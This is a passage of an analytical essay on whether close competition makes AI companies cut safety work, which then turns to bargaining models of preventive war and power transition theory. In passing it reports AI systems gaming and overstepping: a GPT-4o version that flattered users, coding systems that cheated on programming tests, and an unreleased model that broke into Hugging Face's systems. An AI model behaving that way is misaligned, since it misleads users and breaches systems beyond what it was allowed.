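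The results about rivalry come from exploratory analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance, so they are more likely to reflect chance patterns. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). For players who had just played safe themselves, the odds were about 1.8 times as high. When both players had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice fell by about a quarter for each step a player was ahead (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048).

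The effect of a lead is fragile, despite the paper's title. It is not statistically significant when the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113) or uses the originally planned type of model (p = 0.064). In a simpler analysis, a lead was associated with slightly more unsafe play. Players' response to their opponent is better supported, although it also falls just short of significance in the originally planned type of model (p = 0.057).

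A setback in this experiment hurt only the player who suffered it. The results therefore don't show how players would behave in a race where one side's accident harms both. They might be more careful, or they might take more risks because the rival would share the harm.

Followers gave less effort in the patent race but may have taken more risks in the AI race. These results are compatible because extra effort cost money in the patent race, while unsafe development paid more than safe development in the AI race. An AI company that falls behind faces both incentives. Buying more computing power is very expensive, which may discourage it, but shortening its safety tests saves money and time. A follower that can no longer afford to outspend the leader may therefore stay in the race by taking more risks.

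## What AI companies have done when rivals drew close

Most models of the race predict that a developer with a close rival will take fewer precautions. The top American AI companies have been within a few months of one another since GPT-4 lost its lead in 2024, so their conduct offers a rough check on this prediction. It is rough because companies announce their own pauses, whereas news of rushed tests usually comes from leaks, and because nobody can observe how carefully a company would have worked without rivals.

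### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework listing the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they plan to apply. Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, points out in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues that by 2025 all three had reserved the right to relax their safeguards if others did.

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The full *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to first confirm what the rival has done and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from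 Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks.

The last condition limits the damage. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a follower wins by being less careful than the leader, and OpenAI's clause forbids being less careful. If every developer obeyed the same rule, safeguards could fall towards those of the least careful developer but never below them. A single reckless company could still lead the others to weaken their safeguards almost to its own level.

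The clause also rests on a different argument from the racing models. OpenAI argues that its safeguards do less good once criminals can get the same help from a rival model that lacks them. That would be true even for a company that didn't mind losing the race. In this argument, a narrow gap matters only because a close rival reaches the same dangerous capability sooner than a distant one.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, last updated on 17 April 2026, uses similar reasoning. The company says some of its measures would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". It may count the added risk of releasing a model as low if similar models are already available with few safeguards, and may accept its own security as adequate if it matches what others apply to comparable models. Unlike OpenAI, it does not promise in these passages to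 announce such a decision or to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment. That reliance would make it hard to tell when a rival's conduct had changed a decision.

Anthropic made the largest change. Its first policy, from September 2023, committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic had always warned that it might revise this commitment if other developers did not make a similar one, and it revised it on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. It acknowledges that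 this situation "has not yet arisen". Kaplan told Time, as PC Gamer reports, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic now ties its commitments to what its competitors are doing:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
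| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their level of risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily by delaying |

The table has no row for a close competitor with weak safeguards, the case that matters most for the racing claim. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing even in that case, and it clarified in April that it remains free to pause (Anthropic, 2026), but it has not committed to doing so.

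Anthropic has promised to use a significant lead for safety work, a policy that follows from the claim that a lead gives a company slack. The promise lapses if Anthropic loses the lead. It applies only if Anthropic has "highly capable" AI, which roughly means AI that could replace its researchers or has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the capability threshold, judging by its rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest model did not meet the threshold. Even if Anthropic has met it, the company is unlikely to have clear evidence about its competitors, because OpenAI is at most a few months away and keeps some models internal.

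Some changes in 2026 tightened the rules. Google DeepMind added a lower tier of capabilities that call for precautions, and Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. In July, though, Anthropic specified that steady progress would not meet its research threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* that covers legal requirements such as the EU's, and kept its existing framework in use. In August it said it would revise the existing framework.

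These clauses are good evidence that companies expect competition to put pressure on their safeguards, but weak evidence that it already has, because a company can reserve a right and never use it.

### Testing time

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before its release in March 2023. OpenAI had no close rival then, but it did by May 2024. The Washington Post later reported that the company squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date of 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference began. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days, when it had once given them months.

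Brundage sees the same pattern across the industry. The safety reports that companies publish with new models, known as system cards, typically show a few days to a few weeks for external testing. Two years earlier, companies sometimes held models back for many months. He attributes the change partly to competition and partly to better testing procedures.

OpenAI's explanation is that it now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and has built automated tests to keep up. More frequent releases do make the fall in testing time look worse than it is. If a company goes from releasing one model a year after six months of testing to releasing one every two months after two weeks of testing, testing time per model falls by more than 90%, but total testing time a year falls by only about half. Each model also differs less from the one before.

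Brundage replies that if better procedures fully explained the shorter tests, companies would be fixing a larger share of known or easily discovered problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and users found that Anthropic's Claude Code and other coding systems cheated on programming problems. This is a sensible check, but Brundage gives examples rather than a count. Newer models also do more kinds of work for more people, so more faults would surface after release even if testers caught the same share of them.

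His other example is security. Researchers at RAND concluded that the leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state hackers, although the companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years. A hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023, and US prosecutors charged a Chinese national in 2024 with stealing trade secrets from Google. Weak security is dangerous, but it is poor evidence of racing in particular, because theft helps a company's competitors and a close race therefore gives it more reason to protect its models as well as less time to do so.

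Companies have also released models without safety reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Without a report, outsiders cannot check a model before people start using it, though the company may still have run safety tests.

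### Slowing down at a cost

Companies have sometimes held models back even with rivals close behind. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. It released Claude in March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic may have given up an early lead in chatbots by waiting. But it held Claude back only while releasing it would have pushed the public frontier forward, and a rival's release removed that reason for waiting.

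In 2026 Anthropic delayed the general release of a model as capable as Mythos Preview by about two months. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites the delay as one of the company's several costly choices. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi accepts that they were costly but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

OpenAI slowed down in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and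 many research projects had to wait until they met new security standards. Monitoring its models now adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run them. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic followed with a longer delay. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, it postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, without an incident prompting the delay. It also promised not to use a new frontier model for AI research during the first 14 days after training. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) adds that it is moving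 more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Two weeks is about a fifth of the two or three months that separate the leading American companies, and six weeks is at least half. If developers could use only their lead for safety, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, neither company could have done much of this. The simplest version of the racing claim is therefore wrong. One reason may be that accidents hurt the company that causes them. A developer whose model breaks into another firm's systems can lose customers and bring in regulators, however close the race is.

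The sacrifice may also be smaller than it looks. Some of Anthropic's new security protects its commercial secrets. Delaying the start of training may not delay the finished model by as much, since researchers can use the time to improve their methods. Outsiders also don't know how far ahead each company thought it was, and a company with a much better unreleased model could slow down without expecting rivals to overtake it.

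### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

If close rivals make companies reckless, companies should behave more recklessly when the gap suddenly narrows. DeepSeek released R1, a cheap open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised R1 and wrote on X that "we will pull up some releases", an unusually plain admission by an executive of speeding up because of a rival.

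It is harder to identify what OpenAI brought forward. It released o3-mini on 31 January, but Altman had said in December to expect the model around then. On 2 February it launched deep research, an agent that writes reports from online sources, and published the agent's system card 23 days later. In April it added the competitor clause to its safety framework. The clause would cover a release like R1 if R1's capabilities counted as high-risk, but OpenAI did not name R1 as the reason for adding it.

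American officials used R1 as an argument against regulation. On the day of its release, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order requiring developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models to the government. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 proved Trump right. But Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke the order, so the narrower gap was used to justify the decision but did not cause it.

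Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused similar alarm in July 2026. The American and British AI institutes tested its hacking skills, and American companies soon released new models, but they release models so often that we can infer little from the timing about whether they hurried. OpenAI's pause in August is more informative, because within weeks of the K3 announcement the company slowed its training over problems with its own models. The United States later restricted Chinese companies' access to overseas data centres, though concern about Chinese AI had been growing for years before K3.

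The reaction against China after both releases is easier to document than any change in safety work. Two cases are too few to show whether competition from Chinese models affects safety work, and a company that shortened a test because of a Chinese model would probably not announce it.

### Copying good practice

Rivals can also push each other to be more careful. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, and two other leading companies followed, OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies, most of which contain similar elements. Google DeepMind cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies as background to its own. According to GovAI, these frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

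In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a close race could help such practices spread, because companies of similar quality have to compete for staff on something other than quality.

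This is an executive's account of his own company's influence, and safety frameworks could also have spread for other reasons. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi also suspects that some job candidates praise Anthropic's practices to seem like a good fit.

His larger objection is that Anthropic has to build frontier models to have this influence, which encourages others to build them faster. How much this matters depends on whether a company must be first to set an example. Zvi notes that Amodei now accepts that a company can set one from second or joint first place. But one critic, Nathan Calvin, objects to an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this will see a close rival as a threat to its safety work as well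 as its profits.

Copying works best for practices that take little time. A company can write a framework or publish a system card without much delay, but if it waits six weeks, it loses ground unless rivals wait too. Anthropic's own policy reflects this, since the company promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard only if the burden is no greater than it was for the rival. The competitor clauses have also spread, so companies may have copied one another's exceptions along with their rules.

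### Other reasons to hurry

A company without rivals would still want to release its models quickly, because it earns nothing from an unreleased model. Anthropic, for example, was preparing to sell shares to the public during 2026. But a close rival makes waiting more expensive. A monopolist that delays a model by two months receives most of the income two months later, whereas a company with competitors may lose some customers for good. Revenue pressure is therefore partly a separate cause of haste and partly the way competition causes it.

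Faster progress also shortens tests. If a model is out of date after three months, a company that tests it for six months would have nothing current to sell, even if no rival were close. Faster progress also makes a slowdown harder to recognise. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, a company that stopped work for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 21 months. But competition is one reason companies invest so much in faster progress, so an analysis that compared only periods of equally fast progress would miss part of the effect of competition.

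Companies' statements about the race are weaker evidence than their actions, because companies can profit from talk of a race. Transformer reports that technology companies have used the threat of China to argue against regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition would leave the United States behind. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests before release, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, and the company cited the rivalry to argue for faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules. A political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry.

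Transformer also argues that the story misrepresents China, whose main AI strategy focuses on using AI across the economy and does not mention AGI. The heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, but they have far less money for it. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has also supported some of the organisations that shaped American policy towards Chinese AI, and has close links with Anthropic.

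Claims about an AI race can be self-serving and still be true. Companies have used them to seek tighter rules as well as looser ones, as when Anthropic called for stricter export controls on chips. Such claims can also intensify the race. The Action Plan opened by declaring a race for "global dominance", and a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai later complained that it had made arguing for safety much harder in China.

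Companies also name the wrong rival when they lobby Washington. They talk about China, but the competitors close enough to take a leading company's customers and staff are mostly American. OpenAI, for example, rushed GPT-4o out on the eve of a Google event. A national safety law could restrain all the American companies at once. The objection that such a law would help China catch up is a separate claim, and its weight depends on how large and stable the gap between the two countries is.

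## When a state gains by attacking before it falls behind

A state that is losing a race can shorten its safety tests or drop out, as a company can, but it can also attack its rival. It may gain by attacking early if it expects to be weaker later. Political scientists developed the theory of these attacks for conventional and nuclear rivalries, but the reasoning applies to anything that shifts power from one state to another.

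### Why war is a puzzle

War destroys things that both sides want, so two states that know how a war would probably end should prefer a deal that reflects the likely result to fighting. Suppose that two states dispute a prize worth 1 a year, such as control of a region. The first has a 55% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 0.2 a year by fighting. The first state can expect 0.35 a year from war (0.55 − 0.2) and the second can expect 0.25 (0.45 − 0.2). Any deal that gives the first state between 0.35 and 0.75 a year, and the second the rest, leaves both better off than war.

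In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that an explanation of war between rational states must identify what stops them from making such a deal. The lack of a world government to prevent war is not enough, nor is one side's expectation of profiting from it. He finds two convincing obstacles to a deal.

One cause of war is private information. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his own side a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan knew more than Russia did about both armies, but Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and Japan couldn't reveal its war plan without ruining it. Russia refused to compromise, and Japan attacked.

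The other obstacle is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have a reason to break it. Fearon also considers prizes that cannot be divided. But Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that the two sides could draw lots for such a prize, with the same odds as a war but without its losses. Nobody can make the loser accept the result, so this is again a commitment problem.

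### How decline leads to war

To avoid being attacked while it is weak, a rising state could promise to keep giving its declining rival a share that reflects today's balance of power. Once it is stronger, though, it can demand more, and the rival will give in because fighting will be a worse option than it is now. Both sides can foresee this, so the promise isn't credible. The rising state can reliably offer only what it has now, which may be too little to prevent an attack.

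According to Fearon, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once it is weaker, even if it does not expect its rival to attack. In 1914, for example, German and Austrian leaders worried that a stronger Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary, which it could have done without invading anyone. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. In Levy's account of preventive war, by contrast, the motive depends partly on how likely a later war is.

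A simple model shows how large a decline has to be for a state to gain by attacking early. The declining state has a chance p1 of winning a war now and p2 of winning one from next year onwards. War settles the dispute for good and lowers the state's payoff by c a year. The discount factor δ is the value today of a payoff of 1 next year, so a prize of 1 a year forever is worth 1/(1 − δ).

If the state waits, the most its rival can offer this year is the whole prize. From next year, the rival offers just enough to prevent a war, which is p2 − c a year. The two options are therefore worth

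attack now: (p1 − c) / (1 − δ)

wait: 1 + δ(p2 − c) / (1 − δ)

As long as war is worth more than nothing in both periods, the state attacks if

δ(p1 − p2) > (1 − δ)(1 − p1 + c)

This is Fearon's condition, rewritten in terms of the declining state's chances and an annual cost. The left side reflects what the state would lose in later years, and the right side reflects the most its rival could offer this year to make up for that loss.

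The table uses a discount factor of 0.9 and a cost of 0.2.

| Chance of winning now | Chance from next year | Value of attacking now | Most the state can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 3.5 | 4.15 | Peace |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 3.5 | 3.7 | Peace |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 3.5 | 3.25 | War |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 7.0 | 7.3 | Peace |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 7.0 | 6.4 | War |

In this model, a stable balance never leads to war, whether the gap is narrow or wide, because the left side of the condition is zero. A declining state can attack even when the gap is wide, as in the last row, where the state would still be far ahead after its decline.

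A strong state tolerates less decline than one near parity. A state with a 55% chance of winning attacks if it expects that chance to fall by just over seven percentage points, but at 90% a fall of just over three is enough. The stronger state could already win most of the prize by fighting, so one year's concessions add less to what it could get. A state with a chance of 30% or lower never attacks at these values, however far it expects to fall, because war is worth no more to it than the whole prize for one year. This fits Levy's finding that weaker states rarely start preventive wars.

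The model also supports Levy's point that fast shifts are more dangerous than slow ones. If the fall from 0.55 to 0.45 takes two years, with a chance of 0.50 in between, the states stay at peace because the rising state can make a large concession each year, and each has to make up for only half of the decline.

### How hard a bargain the rival will drive

The example may overstate how easily war starts. It assumes that the rising state will eventually take everything it can, leaving the declining state no better off than if it fought then. The losses from war therefore do little to discourage an attack now. The declining state loses 0.2 a year if it fights now, but if it waits, the rising state offers it 0.2 a year less, knowing it will accept that to avoid war.

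Powell asks when war would break out even if the rising state conceded everything it could credibly promise. The rising state can't credibly promise to accept less than it would get by fighting. If war also costs the rising state 0.2 a year, it can credibly promise to leave the declining state up to p2 + 0.2 a year, instead of p2 − 0.2. A fall in the declining state's chance of winning from 0.55 to 0.45 then no longer leads to war. The chance would have to fall from 0.55 to below 0.08, or from 0.9 to below 0.47.

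Powell's general rule is that bargaining must fail if the shift in power within one period is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. If war destroys a fraction d of the prize and both states care a great deal about the future, war follows when

(p1 − p2)(1 − d) > d

A war that would destroy a fifth of the prize therefore requires a shift in power of more than 25 percentage points, unless the declining state expects to do badly in later bargaining, in which case a smaller shift can cause war. Its beliefs about its rival's future behaviour can matter as much as its forecast of power.

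Both models assume that the two sides want the same prize and know it. *Hedging for Better Bets* considers a declining state that is unsure whether its interests conflict with its rival's, and finds that limited containment, short of war, makes it less attractive for a hostile rival to pretend to be friendly. The rival's cooperation then becomes a more believable sign of good intentions, and can persuade the declining state not to attack even when it expects a large shift in power.

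In Powell's condition, the starting balance does not matter for patient states, so a state that is far ahead is no more likely to attack than one near parity. Schub (2017) argues in *Unfair fights* that the starting balance also affects how certain the outcome of a war is and how much the war costs. Once these effects are included, the more unequal the starting balance, the smaller the shift in power needed to cause a war. On this view, the danger begins before a rival approaches parity, while the leader could still win easily, and the approach to parity is not especially dangerous in itself.

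### The costs of war and of peace

If c is larger than p1, war is worth less than zero to the declining state. Even a very bad peace is worth at least zero, so no shift can justify war.

Nuclear weapons can make war this dangerous even if neither side intends to use them. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* argues that deliberately launching a nuclear strike on a rival that can retaliate would be suicidal, so no state would do it unless its existence were already threatened. The danger that a conventional war will escalate by accident is what keeps the peace.

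A small risk of nuclear escalation can be enough to deter an attack. Suppose that a conventional war costs 0.2 a year and that a nuclear war would cost another 10 a year. With a 5% risk of escalation, the expected cost of war is 0.7 a year, and a state with a 55% chance of winning would not attack. A state that expects its chance of winning to fall from 90% to 80% would still attack, but it would gain only slightly by doing so. At a 7% risk, that state would not attack either.

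These results depend on the assumption that the worst outcome of peace is losing the whole prize. A state that expected its rival to destroy it later would accept a much higher risk now.

The cost of deterrence can also cause a war, even without any shift in power. Powell notes that most models leave out this cost, although states have to pay it every year. A state that held half the prize but spent 0.2 a year on weapons to keep it would be left with 0.3. If it had a 55% chance of winning a war that cost 0.2 a year, and the war would end the need for those weapons, fighting would be worth 0.35. The state would therefore attack even though the balance of power was stable.

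In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state about the cost of staying far enough ahead to deter an attack. He worried that this cost, if it continued indefinitely, would "either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. The United States, he wrote, might then have to consider whether it had a duty to start a war at the best moment. It never started one, but the letter shows that a stable gap is less safe if it is very expensive to maintain. *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012) uses the cost of arming to explain the Iraq War.

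### Strikes that only delay a rival

A state that fears a rival's new weapon can bomb or sabotage the programme instead of starting a full war. This takes fewer resources but usually only delays the programme.

Suppose that the shift in power will cost the declining state g a year. A strike has a chance s of delaying the shift by n years, and retaliation will cost r in total. If the rival makes no concessions, the strike is worthwhile if

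s × g × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ) > r

The table shows the largest loss from retaliation at which a state still gains by attacking, when g is 0.1 and δ is 0.9. A loss of 1 equals the value of the whole prize for one year.

| Length of delay | 50% chance of success | 90% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 5 years | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 10 years | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Permanent | 0.45 | 0.81 |

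Doubling the delay from five years to ten adds only about 60% to the value of the strike, because later years count for less. The risk of escalation can easily cancel the gain. If a war causes a loss of 0.2 a year, the total loss is 2, so a 10% chance that the strike leads to war adds 0.2 to the expected loss, enough to rule out a strike with even odds of gaining five years.

The target can also make concessions to avoid a strike. A declining state with a 55% chance of winning a war would get 0.35 a year by fighting, so the target can offer it up to 0.65 more this year. That maximum is worth more than any strike in the table except one with a 90% chance of permanent success. If the states can bargain, the commitment problem does not explain most strikes of this kind. The target must have refused to make a large enough offer, thought the threat was a bluff, or not known a strike was coming.

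A larger shift can make a strike worthwhile. If a state expects its chance of winning to fall from 90% to 30%, it loses 0.6 a year after the shift. A 50% chance of a five-year delay is then worth 1.1, while the rival can add only 0.3 this year. The state therefore gains by striking unless it would lose more than 0.8 to retaliation.

### When the rival's progress is hidden

In the cases so far, both sides knew that a shift was coming. This is realistic for economic growth, which is slow and public. But Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts come from military investments, which a state chooses and can try to hide. If its rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing, and peace prevails. But the state may go ahead with an investment that is hard to detect, hoping to finish the weapon before anyone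 can stop it.

In the earlier example, the rising state receives 0.65 a year while the balance holds at 0.55, and would get 0.75 a year if a secret programme reduced its rival's chance to 0.45. That gain, which would start next year, is worth 0.9 in total. If the rival discovers the programme and attacks, the rising state gets only 0.25 a year from war, a loss worth 4 in total. Ignoring the cost of the weapon itself, the rising state will therefore be tempted to start a programme unless the chance of discovery is at least about 18%.

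The declining state then has to act on suspicion. If it thinks the secret programme is more than about 72% likely to exist, it does better to attack even if its rival offers it the whole prize this year. At 72%, there is still a 28% chance that the state it attacks isn't building anything. Debs and Monteiro likewise conclude that states may strike without conclusive evidence.

Inspections could show whether a state has a bomb, but a refusal is hard to interpret. In a model by Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), a suspected state can open its facilities or risk a strike, and its rival does not know how much the state would lose by being inspected. The state might refuse because it is hiding a bomb or because it is protecting other secrets.

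Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model how a state's suspicion of a rival's nuclear programme changes over time. The rival has to complete two stages to build a weapon, and the state only sometimes learns which stage the rival has reached. The state waits to attack until it learns that the second stage has begun, or until it has gone so long without news that it thinks this is likely enough. If it learns that the programme is still in the first stage, the crisis ends and its suspicion starts to build again from zero.

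How fast suspicion grows depends on which stage is harder. The formula in the Bas and Coe appendix gives these estimates of the chance that the second stage has begun:

| Chance of completing each stage in a year | After 1 year of silence | After 3 years | After 5 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage 20%, second stage 10% | 18% | 43% | 59% | Near certainty |
| First stage 10%, second stage 20% | 8% | 19% | 26% | 44% |

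Suspicion levels off in the second row because a programme that had reached the easier second stage would probably have produced a weapon by now, and the model assumes that everyone would know. A rival that attacks once its suspicion reaches 50% would attack after four years of silence in the first row but never in the second. With the same military balance and costs, war can depend on when a programme happens to advance and when its rival finds out.

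Bas and Coe also find that delaying a programme or monitoring it better may encourage states to seek nuclear weapons, probably because a rival confident of catching the programme later is less inclined to attack it early, which makes starting one safer. This is consistent with Debs and Monteiro, whose peaceful result requires perfect detection, but it means that a modest improvement in intelligence could have the opposite effect from a complete one.

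Deals to stop a programme have a similar problem. In a later paper, Bas and Coe find that such deals are most likely either when the programme is rudimentary or when it seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early deal and keep building.

### Preserving a monopoly and preventing one

Two kinds of state might want to attack over a new technology. One already has the technology and wants to remain the only state that does. Its lead is wide but about to narrow. The other is a state without the technology that wants to stop a rival from becoming the sole owner, and it may face a narrow gap that is about to widen.

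Suppose that the owner's chance of winning a war is 90% now and will fall to 55% when its rival catches up. The second state has a 50% chance against its rival, which will fall to 10% if the rival gains a monopoly. If war costs 0.2 a year, both states prefer to attack. At 0.5, only the owner does, because war at that cost is worth nothing to a state with an even chance of winning. The second state is no longer willing to attack once the cost reaches 0.4, and the owner once it reaches 0.8.

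The owner also knows that the technology works, while the other state has to act on a forecast that may be wrong. But the owner may get what it wants by threats, and it may not mind sharing the technology with a rival it does not expect to be hostile. A state facing a rival's monopoly might also fear for its survival. The model leaves this fear out, because the most a state can lose in peace is the prize.

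Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, rank the two motives in the same order for AGI, but they think neither is likely to lead to war.

### The advantage of striking first

A state's incentive to preempt depends on how much it gains by attacking before its rival does, so the problem can arise even between states whose balance of power has not changed for decades. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than have a shoot-out, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, so without a sheriff neither can trust the other to leave him alone.

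A peaceful division is stable only if neither side can do better by a surprise attack. That is impossible if

(chance of winning by striking first) − (chance of winning if struck first) > combined cost of war

Suppose two equally strong states are dividing a prize, and each would lose the equivalent of 0.2 of its value by fighting. If striking first makes no difference, both states would accept any division that gives each of them between 0.3 and 0.7. If the attacker has a 60% chance of winning, that range shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.6. If the attacker has a 75% chance, each state needs at least 0.55 to give up the option of attacking, so no division can satisfy both.

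This applies only when attacking first improves the odds of winning. If it only makes the war less damaging to the attacker, fewer peaceful deals are possible, but some remain. If new weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely, war can become less attractive to states that care mainly about survival.

Fearon doubts that the extreme case has caused many wars. Even in July 1914, when European leaders thought that striking first was a great advantage, this advantage did not become a concern until late in the crisis, and they also worried that appearing to be the aggressor would hurt them politically. Fearon thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages make other disputes harder to settle by leaving fewer acceptable deals.

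Powell shows that preemptive and preventive war have the same underlying cause. A state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. The remedies differ, because hidden or well-protected forces reduce the advantage of surprise but do little for a state whose rival will soon be much stronger.

### Whether leaders calculate this way

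Leaders do not calculate discount factors, and some evidence suggests that they do not reason as the models assume. A rational leader whose rival refused to back down in a crisis would suspect that the rival was stronger than expected. Fearon knows of no clear case in which a leader concluded this about a rival's military strength. Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that leaders and advisers often treat their information as more precise than it is, especially when they exclude diplomats from the assessment or when the leader has no combat experience.

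Leaders may also have interests of their own. Powell models a governing faction that is more likely to stay in power if it wins a war than if it accepts a settlement. The faction may fight even when a deal would be better for the country as a whole, because the opposition cannot promise the faction the same share of the benefits after it loses office.

Fearon replies that nobody can tell how much irrationality or domestic politics contributes to war without first knowing what rational, unified states would do. Leaders' mistakes also fit into the model, because its chances of winning are the ones leaders believe they have. A state with a 55% chance of winning that will really fall to 50% has no reason to attack, but it will attack if its leaders expect to fall to 45%. The missile gap makes an error of that size easy to imagine.

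More seriously, the models cannot predict individual wars. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The formula also cannot establish that a fall of seven points is safe and a fall of eight is not.

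## What the record of wars says about parity and power shifts

The bargaining models imply that a stable balance of power is fairly safe, whether or not the two sides are equal, and that a large expected shift in power is dangerous. Political scientists have tested both ideas against lists of wars and smaller clashes, and most of these lists start in 1816. Early studies suggested that states of equal power fight more often, but later ones cast doubt on this. Fewer studies have tested the effect of expected shifts, because researchers can't look up what leaders expected.

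### Power transition theory

Power transition theory holds that war is most likely when a rising state becomes as powerful as the dominant one. A.F.K. Organski proposed it in 1958, and he and Jacek Kugler tested it in *The War Ledger* (1980). In their account, the dominant state runs the international order for its own benefit. A rising state that dislikes this order cannot change it while it is weak, so it fights once it has a good chance of winning. The rising state is therefore usually the attacker, whereas in the bargaining models the declining state is.

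Organski and Kugler studied the great powers from 1860 to 1975, in periods of about 20 years, and measured power by national output. Two states counted as equal if the weaker had at least 80% of the stronger's output. For the states strong enough to compete for first place, they found:

| Balance between the two states | Cases | Cases that led to war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Equal, neither overtaking | 6 | 0 |
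| Equal, one overtaking the other | 10 | 5 |

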